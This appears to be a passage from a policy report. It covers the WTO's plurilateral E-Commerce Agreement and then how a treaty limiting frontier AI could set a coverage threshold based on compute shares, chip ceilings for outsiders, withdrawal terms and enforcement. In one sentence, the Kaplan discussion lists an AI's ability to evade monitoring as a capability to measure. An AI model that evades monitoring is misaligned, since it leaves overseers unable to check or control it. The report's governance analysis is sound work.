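| Access to publicly run payment systems | Financial firms from other parties that are established in the country, if it has opened this market |
| Ban on digital duties | People and companies in the parties |
| Dispute settlement | Governments of the parties |

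A party that left the agreement could reverse its reforms. But governments rarely repeal a law on electronic contracts just because a treaty no longer requires it, so outsiders can probably rely on such reforms.

Outsiders also avoid the obligations of joining. India, for instance, can keep the option of charging digital duties while its exporters use other countries' online forms. It can observe the committee, as any WTO member may, but it cannot take part as a party when the group rewrites its rules. The parties might not change much, because they can propose amendments only by consensus, the rule that prevented changes to the IT product list in 1998.

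### The Director-General as depositary

The participants chose the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as depositary, the official who keeps the original treaty, receives acceptances and notifies the parties of them. They also asked the WTO Secretariat to service the agreement. Objectors asked why an organisation of 166 members was doing work for a treaty that the membership had not accepted.

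*The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity* (Mohamadieh, 2026), written for the Third World Network, sets out the legal case against the arrangement. The Marrakesh Agreement makes the director-general the depositary for WTO agreements and for plurilateral agreements, which it defines as those in Annex 4. Mohamadieh concludes that Okonjo-Iweala has no authority to act as depositary for a treaty outside Annex 4, and that doing so commits WTO staff and money without permission.

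On 10 June Okonjo-Iweala sent out certified copies of the agreement anyway. According to *WTO: DG accused of legitimising “illegal” JSI E-Commerce Agreement* (Kanth, 2026), the Secretariat argued that international law and United Nations practice supported her, and that nothing in the Marrakesh Agreement forbade it. Each side is right about part of the text. The Marrakesh Agreement gives the director-general certain depositary duties and doesn't mention others, but listing some duties doesn't obviously forbid accepting more. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets governments choose the head of an international organisation as depositary, but it doesn't settle whether that person needs the organisation's consent.

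India and Pakistan put the matter on the General Council's agenda for 14–15 July. Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance of the agreement, only with using WTO institutions when members had not been consulted. India asked what institutional basis the interim arrangements had and questioned the proposed committee. Brazil and the United States also raised concerns, as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported. The American delegation stressed that the E-Commerce Agreement is "not a WTO agreement".

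The United States is open to small groups of members going ahead. Before Yaoundé, its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "interim plurilaterals" that would let some members act without full consensus, and two months after the conference it led the promise on digital duties. It objects mainly to WTO officials acting without the members' authority. In a paper on reform the month of the conference, it accused the Secretariat of pursuing its own agenda.

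The EU replied that members may bring an agreement into force before it enters Annex 4, and that this one does not bind non-participants or reduce their rights. In EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), it called interim application pragmatic and legitimate, and argued that the WTO must be able to put new rules into effect to remain relevant. Singapore and China also defended the arrangements.

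The more practical objection is that all members contribute to the WTO's budget, including those that want no part in the agreement. India questioned a plan to spend 1 million Swiss francs on servicing it. Okonjo-Iweala answered that the resources were limited and openly reported, and that participants would have to consider how to handle any extra support. Participants could remove much of this objection by paying for the services themselves. They could also make one of their own governments the depositary, as Mohamadieh points out, so even a defeat on this question need not stop the treaty.

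Jane Kelsey's main worry is the precedent. If a group can use the WTO's officials, staff and document numbers without consensus, it has less reason to seek a place in Annex 4, and powerful members can set the organisation's agenda. The worry is fair, but the Annex 4 rule still has some effect, because participants outside the annex have had to build their own dispute procedure and lack the protection from MFN claims that a place in it could give them.

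The coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions on 24 September, but the argument continued at the General Council on 5–6 October. According to Trade β Blog, the United States maintained that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary because members had not accepted the agreement into the WTO, and the EU again disagreed. A General Council decision ordering the director-general to stop acting as depositary would normally also need consensus, so any of the agreement's supporters could block it.

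### Ratification

The agreement is not yet in force. At a meeting in June, the coordinators set mid-2027 as an "ambitious but feasible" target for collecting 45 acceptances. Several governments described their progress there, but the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027* mentions none that had finished.

The EU's procedure matters most because the count could stay low for months and then rise by 27 on the day the EU deposits its acceptance. The European Commission proposed on 13 July that the EU accept the agreement, but the Council of the European Union, where the member governments sit, must first obtain the European Parliament's consent. Switzerland opened a public consultation on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*), so the country is unlikely to ratify before then.

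## What a coverage threshold for AI limits would count

The 90 per cent condition of 1996 relied on customs data, an agreed product list and the WTO Secretariat's calculations. An agreement to limit frontier AI would need equivalents of all three. Its drafters would have to decide what to count, which state each unit belongs to and whose figures to use, and each choice could change which states hold a veto.

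### Compute, chips or developers

The usual candidate is compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Researchers often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Like trade, compute can be added up across countries to work out each state's share. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

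Those shares are based on where the chips are. Chips that Microsoft installs in Malaysia count for Malaysia by location but for the United States by ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Including other American owners, such as SpaceX, would raise the US share further. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China at around 11 per cent, measured by electrical power. Location seems the better basis for a limit, because a government can send inspectors to a building on its own territory regardless of who owns the chips inside.

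Drafters could count chip production instead. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), so Taiwan would be pivotal at any plausible threshold. If the agreement counted the machines that print the finest circuits, the Netherlands would be pivotal, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. If it counted the fast memory that AI chips need, South Korea would be pivotal, because its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it.

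These bottlenecks are narrower than those in nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

But a production test would give vetoes to the wrong governments. Taiwan would have one, but it sells chips and builds few frontier models, so a limit might take away customers without restraining anything Taiwan does itself. China would have no veto, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Taiwan might also be unable to join. It could sign the Information Technology Agreement because the WTO admits separate customs territories, but it could not join a treaty open only to states that most governments recognise.

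Counting frontier developers would come closest to measuring the activity that the agreement restrains. The writer Dror Poleg has charted the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database by country, splitting a model's compute equally when its developers are in several countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the compute. But many of these numbers are estimates by outsiders, and a company could keep its largest model out of the count by keeping it secret.

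| What the threshold counts | Recent figures | Pivotal at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute located in a state | United States 72%, China about 10% | United States; China is on the borderline |
| Compute owned by a state's companies | Five American companies 71%; China around 11% by power | United States; China narrowly |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC makes almost all | Taiwan |
| Machines for the finest circuits | ASML makes all | Netherlands |
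| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung make most | South Korea |
| Training compute of frontier models | United States and China have nearly all | United States; China if it has more than 10% |

Compute located in a state is probably the most practical of these measures, but it is imprecise. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute does not go to the leading labs. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or run smaller models, so a state could have a veto because of compute that the limit would not affect. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how they allocate their compute. If all labs did so and outsiders could check the reports, drafters could count only the compute used to develop frontier models.

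### The sum at 85 and 90 per cent

In late 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put the American share of AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, leaving 5 per cent for everyone else. Epoch AI's newer estimate leaves 18 per cent for all states other than the United States and China, including EU members.

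| Who joins | Share of compute, 2025 estimate | Share of compute, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except China | 85% | 90% |
| Everyone except the United States | 25% | 28% |
| United States and China only | 90% | 82% |

On the 2025 figures, a 90 per cent threshold gives both the United States and China a veto. It also lets them start the agreement by themselves, since together they have exactly 90 per cent. At 85 per cent, China loses its veto because the other states can just reach the threshold without it. The United States keeps its veto at any threshold above 25 per cent.

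In the 2026 figures, China's share is so close to 10 per cent that it is unclear whether the other countries could meet a 90 per cent threshold without it. If its true share is 10.3 per cent, the others can reach only 89.7 per cent and have to wait for China to join. If its share is 9.8 per cent, they can start without it. At a threshold of 85 per cent, they can again start without China, but the United States and China together now need at least 3 percentage points from other countries. A coalition without the United States still reaches at most 28 per cent.

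China's share did not necessarily fall by a third in a year. The 2025 figure comes from a list of large computing clusters, in which Epoch AI found that China had 15 per cent of the performance as of May 2025. The blueprint's chip totals for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI's total for the world is 17.1 million. The newer estimate is meant to cover all AI chips, so much of the difference may come from the method.

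A threshold's effect also depends on the unit counted. According to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Under a 90 per cent threshold, China would have a secure veto if the agreement counted chips, but might have none if it counted computing power. Each government would probably defend the unit that suits it as the more scientific one.

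Drafters could guarantee China a veto under any of these figures by raising the threshold to 95 per cent. That would also give a veto to any other state with more than 5 per cent, and the EU, if it joined as a single party, would be right at 5 per cent in the 2025 estimate.

### Whose figures, and from what date?

Customs records are a good source of data on AI chips, because companies package nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan. Epoch AI used that fact to trace where the chips went. But chips can later move on to other countries, and not every shipment appears in both countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

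In a separate report, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The low figure is under 2 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total, and the high figure is over 9 per cent. The uncertainty about smuggling alone is therefore far larger than the margin that decides whether China has a veto under a 90 per cent threshold. China could remove some of this uncertainty by declaring the chips, but it would have to admit that they were smuggled.

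Choosing the date on which to measure shares is just as awkward, because they can change quickly. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose China has 10 per cent of today's total and gets 5 per cent of the compute added over the next year. At that growth rate, its share would fall to about 6.5 per cent, and a 90 per cent agreement could then take effect without China. Europe 2031 instead assumes that China's share rises to around 15 per cent by 2031.

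American export controls affect how many advanced chips China can buy. If an AI agreement used the most recent data available, as the Information Technology Agreement did, the United States could tighten those controls during ratification and push China's share below the level that gives it a veto. Fixing the shares in the treaty would prevent this, but they would quickly become outdated, so the treaty would need a short deadline for ratification, as in 1997.

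A fixed table would also help settle who calculates coverage. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor national rules, and a registry that gives each advanced chip its own identity number. Either could eventually produce better data than customs records. But an agency created by the treaty would not exist in time to certify that the treaty can take effect, and China would be very unlikely to accept a private research group in that role. The WTO Secretariat already existed in 1997, whereas an AI agreement would have to borrow an existing body or agree on the shares before anyone signs.

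### Kyoto, Paris and the nuclear test ban

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, measured coverage with a fixed table of emissions. Under Article 25, the protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The table used the figures that governments had reported by the day they adopted the protocol. Ukraine had not yet reported, so its emissions did not count. China's emissions, then the second-largest in the world, did not count either, because the emissions test left out developing countries.

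The United States had 36.1 per cent of the total and Russia 17.4. At first neither had a veto, because the other countries could pass 55 per cent without it. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, the remaining countries could reach at most 46.5 per cent without Russia, which gave Russia a veto.

Russia used its position to win concessions. In November 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. A state whose ratification seems unnecessary at signing can therefore demand concessions later if a larger state drops out.

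An AI agreement could not leave as much room as Kyoto did for a large country to refuse. On the 2026 figures, other countries could start without the United States only if the threshold were 28 per cent or lower, and they would then be limiting AI in the countries that have the least of it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the double test but counted emissions from the whole world. To take effect, it needed 55 parties with an estimated 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. China had about 20 per cent in the official table and the United States about 18, so the other countries could have brought it into force without either. It took effect in under a year. Letting each country choose its own target for cutting emissions probably helped as much as the entry rule did, because it kept the stakes low.

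A minimum number of parties could be useful for AI too. With their 2025 shares, the United States and China could meet a 90 per cent threshold on their own and write the rules for everyone. Requiring that, say, 30 states also ratify would give the others some influence without giving any one of them a veto.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses a list of countries instead of a percentage. An annex names 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and all 44 must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Governments adopted it in 1996, and it is still not in force. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Pakistan. India had objected to being on the list because the rule put pressure on it to accept a treaty it had already rejected.

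Much of the test ban treaty's trouble came from the length of its list of required states, though it is usually cited as a warning against naming states at all. On the 2025 figures, a list of only the United States and China would have the same effect as a 90 per cent threshold, and nobody would need to count smuggled chips. It would also secure China's veto, which is uncertain under that threshold when China's share is near 10 per cent. But a list can't adjust if a third country catches up before the treaty takes effect. Drafters could combine the two names with a lower coverage threshold, perhaps 85 per cent, so that the two would still need some other states with large data centres. That seems better than making China's veto depend on a disputed percentage.

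### The limit needs its own definition

An AI agreement would probably need to define its threshold and its limit separately, because the threshold concerns a state's share of some total, while the limit has to apply to a particular model or training run. The Information Technology Agreement used one product list for both its threshold and its tariff cuts.

The limit could also be set in training compute, but measured per model. In 2024 Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion, as the emerging standard for deciding which models need extra government scrutiny. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for strict limits on AI, gives the example of a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations for training and 10<sup>20</sup> per second for running a model. The ceiling also needs counting rules. For instance, if a company trains a small model on the output of a large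 one, the training compute of both counts towards the small model's total.

Training compute is a useful measure because regulators can estimate it before a run begins. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of calculations, so a treaty ceiling on compute would permit more capable models each year unless the parties lowered it.

OpenAI has suggested measuring the model itself, and Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts, piece by piece, text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, or loss. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's internal source code, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. If the logarithm is natural,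 that is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely pieces of text. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about two.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

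Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, but their proposal does not include a coverage threshold. Such a threshold could not be based on perplexity, because models' perplexity scores can't be meaningfully added up across countries the way computers can.

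Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, including scores on an index of overall capability.

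| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same problem, with nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also objects that labs can shift the loss by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone. But Pachocki did say "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Whether the limit would work now depends almost entirely on what those other measurements are.

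Comparing labs is harder still. Each tests its models on its own code, so their losses are not directly comparable. Labs also split text into pieces of different sizes, called tokens. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's. An independent body could fix both problems by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. It would still need a separate test for what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan suggests combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A treaty that used such a combination would need a way to update the tests without giving every party a veto, or it could get stuck as the IT product list did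 in 1998.

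## Free riding when an agreement restrains instead of opening markets

When the Information Technology Agreement started in 1997, governments with 7.5 per cent of trade in the products it covered were outside it. The participants lost some sales because of this free riding, but they kept everything they had gained from one another. Members of an agreement to limit frontier AI could lose far more, because an outsider could build more capable models than theirs while they held back, or cause the disaster they were trying to prevent.

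### Ten per cent in one state or in fifty

In the four-state tariff model, the participants lost access to the 10 per cent of world trade that belonged to D. They would have lost just as much if fifty small states had shared that 10 per cent. A percentage threshold is therefore enough for a tariff agreement, because the total share of trade outside the agreement matters more than who holds it.

But 10 per cent of the world's compute is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million. How quickly that many chips could train a frontier model depends on the size of the training run and the speed of the chips. Keep the Future Human gives 10<sup>27</sup> calculations as an example of a ceiling on a run. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, and the largest runs of 2026 may be bigger still. *An International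 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that chips work at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast but imprecise format. At that rate, one H100 does about 8.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a day.

A single state with all 1.7 million chips could finish the run in a week, or in five weeks with a fifth of them. If the chips were split evenly among fifty states, each would have 34,000 and would need most of a year, even using all of its chips. The agreement could start in either case under a 90 per cent coverage threshold.

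A ceiling on the largest outsider would tell the two cases apart. The parties need some time to notice a forbidden training run and stop it, so no outsider should be able to finish one sooner than that:

*largest acceptable outsider, in chips = calculations in the dangerous run ÷ (calculations per chip per day × days of warning needed)*

| Size of the dangerous run | Ceiling with four months' warning | Ceiling with a year's warning |
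|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | 97 chips | 32 chips |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 970 | 320 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 9,700 | 3,200 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 97,000 | 32,000 |

To give members a year's warning before an outsider could finish a run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, an agreement would have to keep each outsider below about 0.2 per cent of the world's compute, or roughly 32,000 H100 chips. Even a 99 per cent coverage threshold could leave one outsider with 1 per cent, five times that limit. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost around $1 billion, which dozens of governments could afford.

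The ceiling is a number of chips rather than a share because an outsider's training run doesn't slow down when other countries buy more chips. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion. They would set a very low limit, banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. They would also monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, because 16 chips would take two years to do that many calculations.

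Using the test as an entry condition has a serious drawback, because any state above the ceiling could block the agreement by staying out. On Epoch AI's figures, states other than the United States and China have 18 per cent of world compute, or about 3 million H100-equivalents, and a dozen or more of them probably have over 32,000 each. The agreement would begin to resemble the nuclear test ban treaty, which can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The parties could instead start without some of the states above the ceiling and refuse to sell them new chips, but the chips those states already have would keep working for years.

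Outsiders could also pool their chips, so drafters would have to count states that share data centres as a single state. The ceiling would have to fall as training came to need less computing power.

### What two signatures could achieve

The best argument for a coverage threshold in AI is that few states matter. Forty governments had to accept the Information Technology Agreement to cover 92.5 per cent of trade in the products concerned, whereas the United States and China alone have more than 80 per cent of AI compute. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

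A coverage threshold would also protect whichever government signed first, because its companies could carry on as before until its rival signed too. A government that paused alone would give up its lead and have to hope that its rival followed.

Would the leader want to sign at all? Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine this with a simple game. Their report concerns AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or block forbidden uses. In the game, two rival powers each choose between keeping to an agreement and racing for a decisive lead in AI. The agreement is worth 1 to each. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI. For a state that races:

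*expected value of racing = value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning*

A state prefers the agreement when this comes to less than 1. In one example, Aarne and Petrie value winning at 1.5 and put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. A state would then prefer to race only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74 per cent. The table also gives the result for a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

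| State's chance of winning | Value of racing, 10% chance of catastrophe | Value of racing, 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.96 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might join the agreement. On their example figures it would not, though it would if it thought catastrophe twice as likely. They add that the weaker state could offer concessions. It has room to do so, because the agreement is worth 0.73 more to it than a race it would probably lose, and the leader needs only another 0.08 to join. The weaker state might, for instance, accept a smaller allowance of chips.

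The same numbers show why conditional entry is useful. Suppose a state holds back first and its rival uses the time to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. The cautious state's prospects fall from 0.68 to 0.41, whereas they would have been 1 if both states had stopped together.

The game has only two players, so it leaves out the problem of outsiders. A rough way to include them is to give a third state some chance of overtaking both powers while they keep to the agreement, and to count that as a defeat for both. The agreement is then worth 1 minus that chance. Two evenly matched powers would still prefer it unless the third state's chance was above about 32 per cent, but a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning the race would refuse if it was above about 5 per cent. Both figures assume that the third state has no chance of winning if the two powers race. Capable outsiders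 are therefore most likely to deter the leading state, whose signature the agreement needs most.

All these results depend heavily on how much a government thinks winning is worth. If it values winning at 2 instead of 1.5, a 60 per cent chance of winning is enough to make racing attractive. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If so, losing is worth more than zero, and racing is more tempting than it is in the game.

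### Open models and cheaper training

A threshold based on where the chips are would miss some ways capability spreads. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training. In December 2026 the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?* reports 4 to 6 months on published tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass.

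A state can do harm with a downloaded model without training one itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open model that turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. A limit on training would not have prevented this, because the model already existed.

But running a model is much easier than training a better one. The best open model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. If China joined an agreement and applied the limit to its own companies, outsiders would keep the models they had but lose their main source of better ones. The spread of open models is therefore a reason to include China in an agreement and to start it early.

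The falling amount of computation needed for training is a harder problem. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 32,000 chips for a year today would need only 16 in about seven years, and those 16 would cost half a million dollars at 2025 prices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that algorithmic improvements will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run, even if states can verify an agreement. By then, most of the states considered too small to matter for the coverage threshold would be able to break the limit.

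Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. They conclude that an agreement has to restrict research as well as chips. The research limits are probably the weakest part of any such plan, because a few people with ordinary computers could make an important discovery, and inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips. Without those limits, however, an agreement would gain several years at most.

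### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The draft would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and anything larger would be illegal unless the coalition made an exception. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as it allows.

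The draft relies on the two leading powers to start the coalition and bring in the rest, not on a coverage threshold. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could later admit others. The council would decide by consensus and could amend the agreement without asking the other parties. That would avoid a deadlock like that of 1998, when small participants could block changes to the IT product list. But a country such as France or India would have no vote on rules that bound it unless it obtained a seat on the council.

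States that stayed out would face several restrictions:

- Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them.
- They could still rent computing power in a party's data centres, but under monitoring. Parties could end this access too.
- Parties could restrict trade, freeze assets and deny visas if an outsider appeared to be working towards superintelligence.
- As a last resort, a party could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

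No trade agreement in this history lets its members attack a free rider. Scher and colleagues defend the clause allowing such attacks by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They require any attack to be proportionate and to end when the danger does. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

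The draft does address Taiwan, which makes most AI chips but might be unable to sign. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept AI inspections through a similar arrangement.

In a separate post about countries that stay out, MIRI lists problems they could cause without building superintelligence. Researchers could move there, and parties could secretly send forbidden work there. Companies there would not have to pay for compliance, so they could undercut companies in member states, which would then have a reason to lobby their governments against joining. Parties would also have to monitor each outsider, which is most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders and few parties to share the cost. MIRI nonetheless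 thinks a partial agreement could work if states with very large numbers of chips joined and the rest could not buy more. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

### Finke's capable outsiders

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a less hopeful case in which China and the members of NATO have signed, but some states outside the agreement have a much smaller yet real ability to build frontier models. The parties can't switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. This raises the question of how such an agreement should end.

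Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A party could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

The notice period is four months because a state that had been far behind could buy enough chips for a training run at the limit and start to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when the work began would be free to train again by the time the data centre was finished. This assumes that the parties detect the construction at once and have kept their own data centres ready.

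Scher and colleagues require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and to give up or disable its large chip clusters before it goes. After it leaves, the others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. They want to stop anyone from racing, while Finke wants the parties to be able to stay ahead of an outsider that does. A government that feared being overtaken would find the 12-month rule very hard to follow and might stop complying, since it would have to lose its clusters just as the danger grew.

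Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable outsider existed. Even then, a party might be able to leave legally under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, where an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal in narrow conditions. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance to build more advanced AI could qualify. China's 2015 proposal to suspend the IT tariff cuts if coverage fell addressed a similar worry, but an AI agreement would need a way to respond to one fast-growing outsider even if total coverage hardly changed.

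### Certified states and middle powers

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would rely more on trade pressure. They propose an International AI Organisation that would certify whether each country's rules for AI developers met international standards. To get a certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lacked one. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare this with the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU's market. They argue that if the United States and China adopted such a scheme, other states would have a powerful reason to join.

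Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty of their own. Developers could train above a compute limit if they passed audits, and government safety institutes could have a model's development paused if they found the risk unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues set no coverage threshold for the treaty, but say it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. The proposals they review would start regulating at anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so there is little agreement on the number that matters most for the largest-outsider test.

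A proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, has a coverage threshold and could begin without either superpower. Middle powers would form a coalition that took effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. The European Union and India could just about meet both conditions by themselves. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, restrict imports of their AI services and impose heavier sanctions as those countries came closer to superintelligence. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence.

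This threshold measures bargaining power, whereas the Information Technology Agreement's measured the activity participants were changing. The coalition would begin with very little of the world's compute, which its founders expect to be enough only to pressure the superpowers. It would have some leverage if the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan joined, because the superpowers depend on them for chips and chipmaking machines.

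Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan an admirably honest account of what such a strategy would take, but sees no way that the American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. This objection is strong because the United States could threaten members one at a time with tariffs or the loss of military protection, and many of them rely on it for both trade and defense. The plan's low threshold would let the coalition start early, but fewer members would then share the burden of American retaliation.

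### Sharing benefits, reserving them or banning trade

An AI agreement could treat outsiders in any of the ways that trade agreements have, but with different results.

| Treatment of outsiders | Trade or environmental example | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the benefits with everyone | Information Technology Agreement | Open models and cheap computing power for all states | A state can take the benefits and ignore the limit |
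| Reserve them for parties | Government Procurement Agreement | AI chips and supervised data centres for parties only | Outsiders still enjoy the lower risk of disaster |
| Restrict trade with outsiders | Montreal Protocol | No chips for outsiders and no imports of their AI services | A state that wants a military lead may accept the cost |

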